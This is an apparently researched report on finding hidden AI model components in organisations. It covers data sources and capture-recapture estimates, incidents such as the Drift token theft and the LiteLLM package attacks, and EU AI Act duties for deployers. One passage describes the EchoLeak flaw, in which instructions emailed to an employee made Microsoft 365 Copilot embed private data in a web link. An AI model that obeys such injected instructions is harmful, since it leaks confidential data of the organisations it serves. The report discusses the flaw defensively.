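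The case for informing employees is plausible, but the trial didn't test whether the notice changes what they do. A notice alone doesn't stop an agent from sending medical reports to an unknown provider. The researchers also acknowledge that people may tire of a notice that returns every hour. The records also raise a privacy problem, because the hourly findings together show when each person works with an agent. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must consult the works council before introducing this kind of monitoring.

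The notice could be more useful for an inventory if it also included questions for employees about what the agent does and who relies on it, because a scan can't detect either.

### Network logs, gateway logs and bills

A company can also look for models in records it keeps for other reasons. The table shows what three kinds of record would contain about the insurer's six components.

| Component | Network log | Gateway log | Bills |
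|---|---|---|---|
| Email classifier | A connection to the provider | Nothing | The provider's charges |
| Local search model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Summariser | A connection to the suite | Nothing | The price of the suite |
| Document reader | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nightly script | A connection to the provider, if the laptop uses the company network | Nothing | Nothing, unless the analyst claims the cost back |
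| Letter drafting | A connection to the gateway | Each request and the chosen model | The provider's charges to the gateway's account |

Network logs have the broadest coverage but give little detail. They record that a computer contacted a provider but not which program made the contact, so it is hard to tell an approved application from an unapproved script that calls the same provider. Laptops outside the office may not appear in the logs. Tools that search these logs also depend on a catalogue of applications. Microsoft's lists more than 31,000, but Canale and Soulis quote the company's documentation as saying that its tool "can't discover apps that aren't in the catalog".

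The gateway log is the most informative of the three for the letter-drafting function, but it contains nothing about anything else. Bills can reveal an undeclared component, because the finance department may ask about an unexplained charge from a model provider. However, a bill may show only an account and an amount, and free models don't appear on bills.

None of these records covers activity inside a vendor's cloud. The suite's vendor has the network log and the bill that would identify the summariser's model. The insurer has only a record of its connection to the suite, which looks the same as it did before the suite had a summariser.

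Each record has different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. *The Shadow SaaS Audit Playbook That Actually Surfaces Spend* (2026), a blog post about unapproved online services, recommends comparing payments, staff sign-ins, network logs and a staff survey. It reports that this approach found around 85% to 90% of actual usage at two organisations, though any recall figure depends on knowing the true total.

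### Estimating what two lists missed

An auditor with two lists can estimate the total, including items on neither list, from how much the lists overlap. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many in a second catch have marks. The rough estimate of the number of open-source Android apps with language models came from the same calculation, applied to two overlapping searches.

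Suppose a scan of the insurer's code finds 30 model components across the whole company and an analysis of its network traffic finds 24, of which 15 are on both lists. The insurer then knows of 30 + 24 − 15 = 39 components. The code scan found 15 of the 24 components in the traffic, or 62.5%. If it also found 62.5% of all components, the 30 on its list are 62.5% of the total:

total = 30 × 24 / 15 = 48

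By this estimate, there are nine components that neither search found, and the two searches together had a recall of 81%. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the overlap between the searches depends partly on chance. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from the 39 already known to about 57.

These figures are invented, and no published AI inventory appears to have used the method, but researchers have applied it to other computer records. *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2017) describes combining sources such as server logs to estimate how many internet addresses were in use. In mid-2014 the researchers had observed about 750 million addresses and estimated a total of 1.1 to 1.2 billion. On small networks where they knew the true number, estimates of this kind were much closer to it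 than a count of the observed addresses. The researchers used more than two sources and more advanced models than the formula above.

The simple formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a component on one list is no more likely than any other component to be on the second. It also assumes that all components are equally easy to find, but some are much easier than others. A program that calls a well-known provider every minute through a standard library will probably appear on both lists, while one that runs once a quarter and uses unusual code may appear on neither.

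The next table shows how this could mislead the insurer. It has the same 30, 24 and 15 components as before, but the true total is 96.

| | Really present | Found in code | Found in traffic | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 24 | 21 | 16 | 14 |
| Hard to find | 72 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| All components | 96 | 30 | 24 | 15 |

The formula gives the correct total within each row, since 21 × 16 / 14 = 24 and 9 × 8 / 1 = 72. For all the components together it gives 48, which is half the true total of 96. The easy components make up most of the overlap, so the code scan appears to find 62.5% of all components when it really finds 31%. Estimating each group separately would fix this, but the auditor would have to know which group each component belongs to. The estimate for the hard group would also depend on a single match, and a second match would reduce it from 72 to 36.

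Public health researchers have the same problem with disease registers. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases. If those cases are also more likely to be on a second list, the estimated total is too low and the register looks more complete than it is.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. The code scan may list a function by its file name while the traffic analysis lists it by a server's address. If the auditor misses three such matches, the overlap falls from 15 to 12 and the estimate rises from 48 to 60. Local models cause a similar error because they can appear in the code but never in the traffic. If six of the 30 components in the code are local, the auditor should set them aside, calculate 24 × 24 / 15, which is about 38, and then add the six back to get 44.

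More lists help, because a third lets an auditor check whether the first two tend to find the same things. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of medical studies, recommends using at least three lists. Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found that, with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. An auditor with only two lists should therefore treat a figure like 48 as a reason to keep searching, and should not report 81% as the inventory's recall.

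The estimate excludes any component that neither list could contain. Zander and colleagues left out devices such as printers behind a firewall for this reason. The insurer's estimate also excludes its summariser and document reader. To estimate how many such components it has, the insurer would need two other lists that could include them, such as its suppliers' answers and a survey asking adjusters which screens show text or figures that no colleague entered.

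## Incidents in which a model component was overlooked

An auditor can spend months estimating how many model components a company has missed, but after a security breach staff have only hours or days to find out whether the company uses a particular component and what it can reach. Three security cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much organisations knew when they had to find this out. Usually somebody knew that the component existed but had overlooked something about it, such as a connection that still worked. The fourth case, a strike on a school in Iran, concerns how little a model's developer may know about where and how the model runs.

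### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers of its maker, Salesloft, had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers. Such a connection uses an access token, which lets one program read data in another without a password. Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, used Drift to let visitors contact it, but the token also gave access to the text of Cloudflare customers' support cases.

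An intruder got into Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025 and then took customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. SecurityWeek, reporting on an FBI warning, said more than 700 organisations were hit. The intruder needed only the access given to Drift's chat agent, so the theft didn't depend on anything the agent wrote.

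Cloudflare later established that the intruder first logged in on 12 August and copied the support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August. Cloudflare told its own customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft. Some of them had pasted access keys into their support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. Those customers had no reason to list Drift in an inventory, because they had never bought it.

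Other companies learned of the problem between 22 and 28 August, judging by the dates in an unsigned online list, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*.

The advice also changed that week. Salesloft first told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce, and Google's security researchers repeated this on 26 August. Two days later, the researchers withdrew that advice because they had found that the intruder had also read email in a very small number of Google accounts through the Drift Email feature. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as stolen (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Companies that had stopped looking after the first notice had to reopen their investigations and check all of Drift's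 connections.

Several technology companies published accounts of what they found. The table draws on those from Cloudflare, Elastic, SpyCloud (*Salesloft Drift Incident*) and Sophos (*Advisory*, 2025). The Sophos account also covers Secureworks, which is part of Sophos.

| Company | Its link to Drift | How it learned of a possible exposure | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Drift connected to Salesforce | Notice from its suppliers | Text of support cases |
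| Elastic | Drift connected to a mailbox | Its own check after the public announcement | Emails in one inbox |
| SpyCloud | A former customer whose token still worked | Notice from outside | Customer records in Salesforce |
| Sophos | Drift with no direct connection to Salesforce | Public advisories, then questions to suppliers | Support data of 20 customers, held by another company |
| Secureworks | Drift and its connections shut down in April 2025 | Public advisories | None known |

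Elastic's experience is the best evidence that it helps an organisation to know its software components. Nobody had notified Elastic that it was affected, but it knew it used Drift, so it searched its systems and found the exposed inbox. A few of the emails contained credentials that might still have worked, and Elastic warned the affected customers. Elastic did not mention a formal inventory, so a well-informed security team may have been enough.

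SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials, was no longer a Drift customer, but the token connecting Drift to SpyCloud's Salesforce records was still active. Secureworks, by contrast, had closed its connections when it stopped using the product. An ordinary inventory might have made SpyCloud's active token harder to notice, since people tend to delete an entry when a contract ends. The US federal inventory lists a discontinued use for another year, and a company could keep entries for a similar period while it confirms that every token has been revoked.

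Sophos could not have found its 20 exposed customers in a list of its own software, because the data was in another company's system. Sophos asked the suppliers whose products it had connected to Drift whether they were affected. By 3 September, two of the three suppliers named in its advisory had said they were not affected, and Sophos was still waiting to hear from the third.

An inventory would not have stopped the theft, which was over before Salesloft told anyone. It might have reduced the damage if someone had read the entry beforehand and asked why a chat agent for website visitors could open every support case. Customers would also need to keep the entry up to date, because since the breach Clari/Salesloft has announced three more companies that process data for Drift and its other services: Confluent from February 2026, Ada Chatbot from March and 1Mind from May.

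### A gateway package inside other packages

LiteLLM is open-source software for sending requests to many model providers in one format. Developers use it as a code library or run it as a model gateway. An inventory that lists only language models would omit it, although it may handle the access keys for all of those models.

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions of the LiteLLM package, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole passwords and access keys. They had obtained a publishing token through a compromised version of Trivy, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their software for security flaws. Companies also use Trivy to list the components of their software, and it is one of the SBOM generators that Prado and colleagues tested.

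The first public warning came from the company FutureSearch, where an employee noticed that a powerful laptop had almost stopped responding. *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* (FutureSearch, 2026) reports that the employee traced the problem to an MCP server in a code editor, which had automatically downloaded LiteLLM as a "transitive", or indirect, dependency. The employee found the two malicious versions because the malware slowed the laptop down, not because anyone had checked a list of components. PyPI, the Python package index, withdrew both versions about 40 minutes after the first appeared.

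Other users then had to find out whether they had LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that agent frameworks, MCP servers and similar tools might have installed it without the user choosing it. Programs set to install an exact, older version of LiteLLM were safe, but those that allowed the latest version could have received the malware. LiteLLM's official container specified exact versions, so customers who used it were unaffected.

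An inventory therefore needed the version and the time of installation as well as the name. A developer can check the currently installed version with one command, but companies often build their software on temporary machines that they delete after each run. A list compiled the next morning could be correct and still omit LiteLLM, even though the attackers already had the company's keys. LiteLLM published two scripts, contributed by a user, that search the logs of past runs for the bad version numbers.

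A company that had saved an SBOM for each run could have searched those files instead, if the generator had recorded indirect dependencies. This would probably have saved large companies a lot of work. The SBOMs would not have covered a laptop like the one at FutureSearch, where a plug-in fetched the package outside any official build.

The first broad estimate of the damage appeared in August, more than four months after the attack. The security company CloudSEK put it at 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines, the automated processes that test and assemble software, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK cautioned that the figures were a reconstruction of who was exposed and still needed independent verification. SC Media's headline omits this caution and describes the organisations as "impacted". The summary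 in Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) more carefully says that the malicious versions "may have exposed" credentials. The number of organisations that suffered a loss is still unknown.

A second attack, in October, shows the limits of even a very good inventory. LiteLLM reported that on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. This time the attackers' code was also in the container images, so using the official container did not protect customers as it had in March. A digital signature proves who issued a file, and this one correctly identified LiteLLM. An inventory could have recorded the right name, version and publisher with a valid signature, and the software would still have stolen the company's keys. The inventory would have helped only after the warning, when the company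 needed to find the affected computers.

The cause was an access key that LiteLLM had published by accident in May. The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). SpyCloud's old token had stayed active in much the same way. Users downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. If an attacker then uses those models, the victim's account has model activity that no employee started and no inventory lists, and the victim may first learn of it from an unexpected bill.

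The gateway can also hide a provider from a list of packages. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package that developers use to call models from Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack explained that LiteLLM's users were safe because LiteLLM contacts Mistral with plain web requests and never installs the package. A company that searched its software for Mistral's package would therefore find nothing, even if its gateway sent customers' letters to a Mistral model every day.

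### A known assistant that could read too much

Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, knew they had it. In January 2025 the security group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot, later named EchoLeak. An attacker could email an employee instructions that made Copilot put private data into a web link. Microsoft had rolled out a fix by 11 June (Willison, 2025). There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

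The flaw was serious because Copilot could read a company's confidential material. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, stored files, chat messages and internal documents. Copilot had this access by design, so that it could answer questions about a company's files, but this also meant that the same model could process a stranger's email and a confidential contract at the same time.

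A list of components would not have helped customers during the five months when Aim Labs and Microsoft knew about EchoLeak, the flaw in Copilot, and the public did not. Afterwards, a complete list would have let customers identify Copilot immediately, but this would have helped little because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, marks such cases with the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which it applies to EchoLeak.

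A fuller inventory entry might have helped before anyone discovered the flaw. Willison called the underlying problem a "lethal trifecta", in which a system can read private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. An organisation whose inventory records all three can look for that combination without knowing of any particular attack.

The invented insurer's email classifier reads text from strangers, but it can only choose a label and move the message to a queue, so it has no obvious way to send data out. The summariser reads claim files, which contain medical details and letters from outsiders, and those letters could include instructions for the model. If the adjuster's screen also displays links or images from the summary, the summariser has all three properties. The insurer's entries already have fields for the data a component reads and the actions it may take, and the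 insurer could add one for who can supply text to the model.

Restricting the summariser's access to letters from outsiders would make it miss much of a claim. Blocking links in its summaries would inconvenience the adjusters much less. The insurer would need the vendor's help to do this, but it can only ask if somebody has noticed the risk.

### What a model's provider can see

During the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The US military was using Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, to help select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software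 was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). It has not been publicly established whether Claude had any part in choosing the target.

The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. It is plausible that he would not know about Claude's role, because Palantir hosted Claude for the Pentagon on classified networks, and Anthropic has no general right to inspect activity there.

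People already knew that Claude was in Maven, so an inventory would not have answered the question either. To find out whether Claude had handled information about the school, an investigator would need a log that links individual requests to individual targets. If such a log exists, the military or Palantir would have it. Even that log might show that Claude had correctly summarised an old report, in which case the error would be in the intelligence.

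Civilian providers have a less extreme version of the same problem. The table is based on the assumption that each of the insurer's remote models runs on its provider's own computers.

| Component | What the model's provider can see | What it can't tell from that alone |
|---|---|---|
| Email classifier | Requests from the insurer's account | Whether anyone checks the labels |
| Local search model | At most, that someone downloaded the weights | Whether anyone uses them |
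| Summariser | Requests from the suite vendor's account | Which insurer's adjuster reads the summary |
| Document reader | Requests from the reader maker's account | That the suite and the insurer are involved |
| Nightly script | Requests from the analyst's own account | That investigators rely on the results |
| Letter drafting | Requests from the gateway's account | Which program asked for the letter |

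The text of a request may reveal more, such as the insurer's name at the top of a claim form, but a provider may have promised not to read its customers' data. If a cloud company such as Amazon hosts the model, the model's developer may see even less. Some of this ignorance is desirable, because a provider that knew every use of its models would hold a detailed record of its customers' business, which most hospitals and insurers would not want.

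A provider can therefore warn only its account holders about a fault. For the document reader, a warning would have to pass from the provider to the reader's maker, then to the suite's vendor, and then to the insurer. Similarly, Salesloft told Cloudflare about the Drift theft, and Cloudflare told its customers ten days later.

### What incident records contain

People often use public databases of AI incidents to learn from such events. The OECD runs a monitor that collects and sorts news reports. Its entry *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) has fields for the industries and groups affected, the types of harm, the principles at stake and the AI system's task. The entry names LiteLLM but not the two compromised versions or the hours when they were available, so a company could not use it to check whether it was affected.

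The OECD monitor's entry lists the system's task as "Content generation". LiteLLM passes requests to models that generate content, and the attack stole passwords, so anyone counting incidents by task would misclassify this one. The explanatory text, which the monitor labels as AI-generated, also describes the harm as "realized or ongoing", although CloudSEK had warned that its figures were unverified. The OECD asks readers not to report the monitor's information as its official view.

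The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection based largely on press reports, has fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. These fields work well for a well-known chatbot. But suppose the insurer's document reader misread a medical bill and the insurer wrongly refused a claim. A journalist would probably name the insurer and perhaps the suite's vendor, but would mention the language model inside the reader only if someone at the reader's maker had told them about it. Otherwise, a count of incidents by model would omit this one, and visible models would look more error-prone than hidden ones.

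Security advisories are more useful than either database for finding a component. PyPI's report identifies the LiteLLM attack by a standard number, PYSEC-2026-2, which software can compare with a company's SBOMs. The Drift theft had no such number, because the problem was stolen tokens rather than a faulty version. Sophos's advisory has "N/A" in the field for it. Customers could search only for the product's name, which would not have matched an inventory that listed Drift as "website chat".

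## The EU AI Act and models a deployer does not know about

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company can break the law by using a model it doesn't know it has. The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and deployers, which use AI systems in their own work.

Suppose an employer rents recruitment software that stores applications. In January 2028 the vendor releases an update with a language model that summarises each application and ranks the applicants for each job. The release notes mention "smarter candidate lists", but nobody in the personnel department reads them. Recruiters notice the new order and start with the applicants at the top.

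### What applies in December 2026

The example is set in 2028 because the duties that matter most do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Lawmakers explained in its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

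| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Duties of companies that supply general-purpose models, such as large language models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency about AI and its output | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
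| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An employer can already break the ban on inferring emotions without knowing it. If a vendor added a feature that guessed applicants' moods from video interviews, the employer would probably be breaking the law, because the ban covers using such a system as well as selling it.

The literacy duty originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that governments encourage such training instead. Lawmakers kept a weaker duty on organisations, which must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The employer could comply by teaching recruiters about chatbots, leaving out the ranking because nobody knew about it.

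### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer is an organisation "using an AI system under its authority", whether or not it knows about the system. The employer's recruiters open the ranked list every morning in software that the employer rents and controls, so it would probably struggle to argue that it does not use the system because it has never heard of it.

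The vendor is the provider because it offers the system under its own name, even though another company developed the language model. In Law Insider's *Role as Integrator Sample Clauses*, a supplier instead declares that it "acts solely as an integrator of AI components". Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also treated integrators as a separate group, but the Act does not. Under the Act, a company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system is a "downstream provider", so the clause probably wouldn't release the vendor from a provider's duties.

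An employer can become a provider without intending to if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. Many employers put their logo on the pages where people apply for jobs, and it is unclear whether that counts as putting their name on the system that ranks applicants. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

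Shadow AI can also give an employer a provider's duties, including testing and technical documentation. This may happen if a recruiter ranks applicants with a general office assistant whose maker has clearly excluded such uses. The employer would probably also be a provider if an analyst wrote a ranking script like the one the insurer's investigators rely on, because the Act covers systems that an organisation develops for its own use.

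### When the suite becomes high-risk

A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, or assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance. Handling claims is not on the list, so if the invented insurer were in the EU, its six components would probably not be high-risk, even the one that reads medical reports.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out an exemption for systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm. A provider can claim it if, for example, the system performs only "a narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a person's assessment. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance at work.

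The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explains how officials would apply these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. According to the Commission's *Employment* page, tools that schedule interviews or arrange information from CVs in a searchable database are exempt, but a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it.

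The summariser is harder to classify. According to an article published by Mondaq, the guidelines allow an exemption for some systems that only summarise documents. But a summary that calls an applicant a weak communicator evaluates a person, which is probably profiling. The vendor also couldn't claim a separate exemption for the summariser in this suite if it feeds the ranking. The European Commission wants to treat several components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, so that vendors can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The law firm Freshfields noted that only "genuinely separable" components can be treated separately.

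The Commission also wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", although it may help to show that a task is only preparatory. US agencies, by contrast, can keep a use out of the high-impact category by arguing that an official's judgement was the principal basis for the decision.

The vendor classifies the system before releasing it, and the classification does not depend on what the employer knows. If the vendor wrongly decides that the ranking is exempt, the employer may receive no instructions or warning.

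Whether the high-risk duties apply also depends on the release date. If the vendor had released the ranking in March 2027, they would apply only if the system's design changed significantly after 2 December 2027. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) The employer would therefore need to know when the vendor added the model and what had changed since.

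It is unclear whether replacing the language model behind the ranking would be a significant change. The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that officials are preparing guidelines on "substantial modification", a related term. Model providers can change what they serve under a fixed model name, so the system's legal status could change without the employer, or even the vendor, noticing.

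### What suppliers must tell the provider

From December 2027, Article 25 will require the vendor to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model or other component of a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

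Companies that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they publish a general-purpose model. A vendor that downloads such a model from a public website may therefore need an agreement with a publisher it has never dealt with.

The vendor receives information under these agreements, but it doesn't have to pass all of it on. For a high-risk system, it must give the employer instructions for use that describe the system's purpose and known limits. The employer could learn from them that the ranking exists, but not necessarily whose model produces it, because Article 13, which lists their contents, does not expressly mention the model's name. The vendor must describe its use of other companies' pre-trained systems, but it does so in technical documentation prepared for the authorities. An employer that wants the name should ask for it in the contract,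 perhaps using the fields in the G7's voluntary guide.

Information about a model is harder to get when the supply chain is longer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real chains as often far more complex than the roles in the Act. If the vendor had bought the ranking from another firm, as the insurer's suite vendor did with the document reader, it would have to rely on that firm to explain what the model's developer had disclosed.

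### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. The table applies the main ones to the employer.

| Duty | If the employer doesn't know about the model | Does the wording excuse ignorance? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system | Nobody has the task of checking or overruling the ranking | No |
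| Monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk | Recruiters mistake a faulty ranking for a weak group of applicants | Not for monitoring; the duty to suspend depends on having a reason |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | The employer may delete the logs in a routine clean-up | No, but the duty covers only logs under the employer's control |
| Inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work | Employees who apply for promotion don't learn that a model ranks them | No |
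| Inform people about whom the system helps to make decisions | Outside applicants don't learn of it either | No |

If the vendor switches the ranking on overnight, the employer can breach its duty to inform workers before it has a chance to notice the change. A contract that forbids new AI features without the employer's consent could prevent this, as could a setting that keeps them off by default.

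Ignorance may still reduce the penalty. Under Article 99, authorities consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent, and what measures the organisation had taken. An employer that asked the vendor in writing whether the suite contained AI, and received a false answer, would have a much stronger case for a lower penalty than one that never asked.

A rejected applicant may also have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. An employer that didn't know about the ranking would reply, in good faith, that its recruiters had made the decision. The applicant would then have little reason to suspect that a model had ranked them 140th and that nobody had read their application.

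### Registration

Article 49 requires providers to register most systems on the Annex III list in an EU database before releasing them, even if they consider a system exempt. The Commission had proposed dropping registration for exempted systems, but lawmakers kept it because they considered it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for claiming the exemption or list the countries where they offer the system. The database should still show which condition the provider relied on, and authorities can request the full assessment.

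The employer could find models it doesn't know about by looking up each of its software products in the database once a year. It would find the ranking this way, provided the vendor had registered it under a recognisable name.

Private employers don't register their own use, so an authority that learned of a fault in the ranking could find the vendor in the database but would need the vendor's customer list to find the employers. US federal agencies, by contrast, list their uses in the federal inventory but may leave out the model.

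Public authorities in the EU must register their use of high-risk AI systems, and they may not use one that is missing from the EU database. A town council that didn't know about the ranking would neither register its use nor check the database, but the Act's wording makes no exception for deployers that are unaware.

### Transparency and serious incidents

The transparency duties in Article 50 help little in this case. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, but the applicants never exchange messages with the ranking model. Providers must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. If this duty covers the summaries, the employer could discover the model by searching its files for the marks. But systems that don't substantially alter the material they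 receive are exempt, and a vendor might argue that this exemption covers summarising. Since both duties fall on the provider, the employer doesn't break them by being unaware of the model.

Reports of serious incidents depend much more on what the employer knows. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Suppose the model ranks people with career breaks lower, and this puts many women at the bottom of the list. If that amounts to unlawful discrimination, it could be a serious incident.

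An employer that identifies such an incident must immediately inform the vendor and then the authorities. Under Article 73, the vendor must normally report it within 15 days of learning of it. An employer that sees only a falling share of women among new staff has not identified an incident, so it doesn't break its duty to inform. But if it has failed to monitor the system, it has probably broken a separate duty. Meanwhile, the vendor's other customers may go on using the same ranking.

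The Omnibus did not postpone the articles on registration and incident reports. But both depend on the classification rules, which apply to recruitment only from December 2027, so they probably have no practical effect on the suite before then.

### Whether the Act requires an inventory

No article of the Act requires every organisation to keep a full AI inventory, although companies that sell compliance products commonly claim that the Act does. Providers must document and register certain systems, public authorities must register some uses, and deployers must keep logs of high-risk systems. None of these duties requires a private company to list all its AI, let alone every model component.

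The website Agent Liability EU tells deployers that "the full Article 26 file" must include an "oversight register", but Article 26 does not require a general compliance file or a register of that kind. An employer does have to assign competent people to oversee the ranking, and a register is one sensible way to record who they are.

Other advisers were more careful. In *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggested that companies consider reviewing how they map their uses of AI. David Smith of The DPO Centre, a consultancy, advised organisations to use the delay to find out where they use AI and to document their reasons for each classification.

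This advice makes sense because a company has to examine more systems than the law regulates. If the employer has 120 software features that use AI and three are high-risk, Article 26 applies only to those three. But someone has to check all 120 to find them, and check again when a vendor releases an update. An authority could also argue that a company that never checked had failed to take the "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that Article 26 requires. For each of the other 117, a line with the product, the purpose and the reason for the classification would probably be enough. The Act gives the employer no reason to record which model versions those features use.

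### Duties for the supplier or the deployer

In 2021 more than 100 civil society organisations issued a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, asking lawmakers to put more duties on deployers. They wanted deployers to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before using it. Lawmakers later required such assessments mainly from public bodies and from companies that provide public services, credit, or life and health insurance, so most private employers don't have to do one.

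MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reports that, during work on the Omnibus, parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. Lawmakers also relaxed the literacy duty, citing the burden on smaller companies in particular, after stakeholders said that strict obligations did not suit every organisation. The integrator clause suggests that some suppliers would rather not be responsible as providers for models they did not develop.

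It seems fair to make the vendor responsible for disclosing the model and the employer responsible for supervising its use. The vendor knows that it added a model and can tell all its customers at once, while only the employer can see whether its recruiters read past the tenth name on the list.

The Act only partly follows this division. Vendors must give customers instructions for high-risk systems, but have no general duty to tell business customers that an update adds a language model. If the vendor considers its ranking exempt, the employer may have to find the system in the EU database or work out for itself why the order of applicants has changed.
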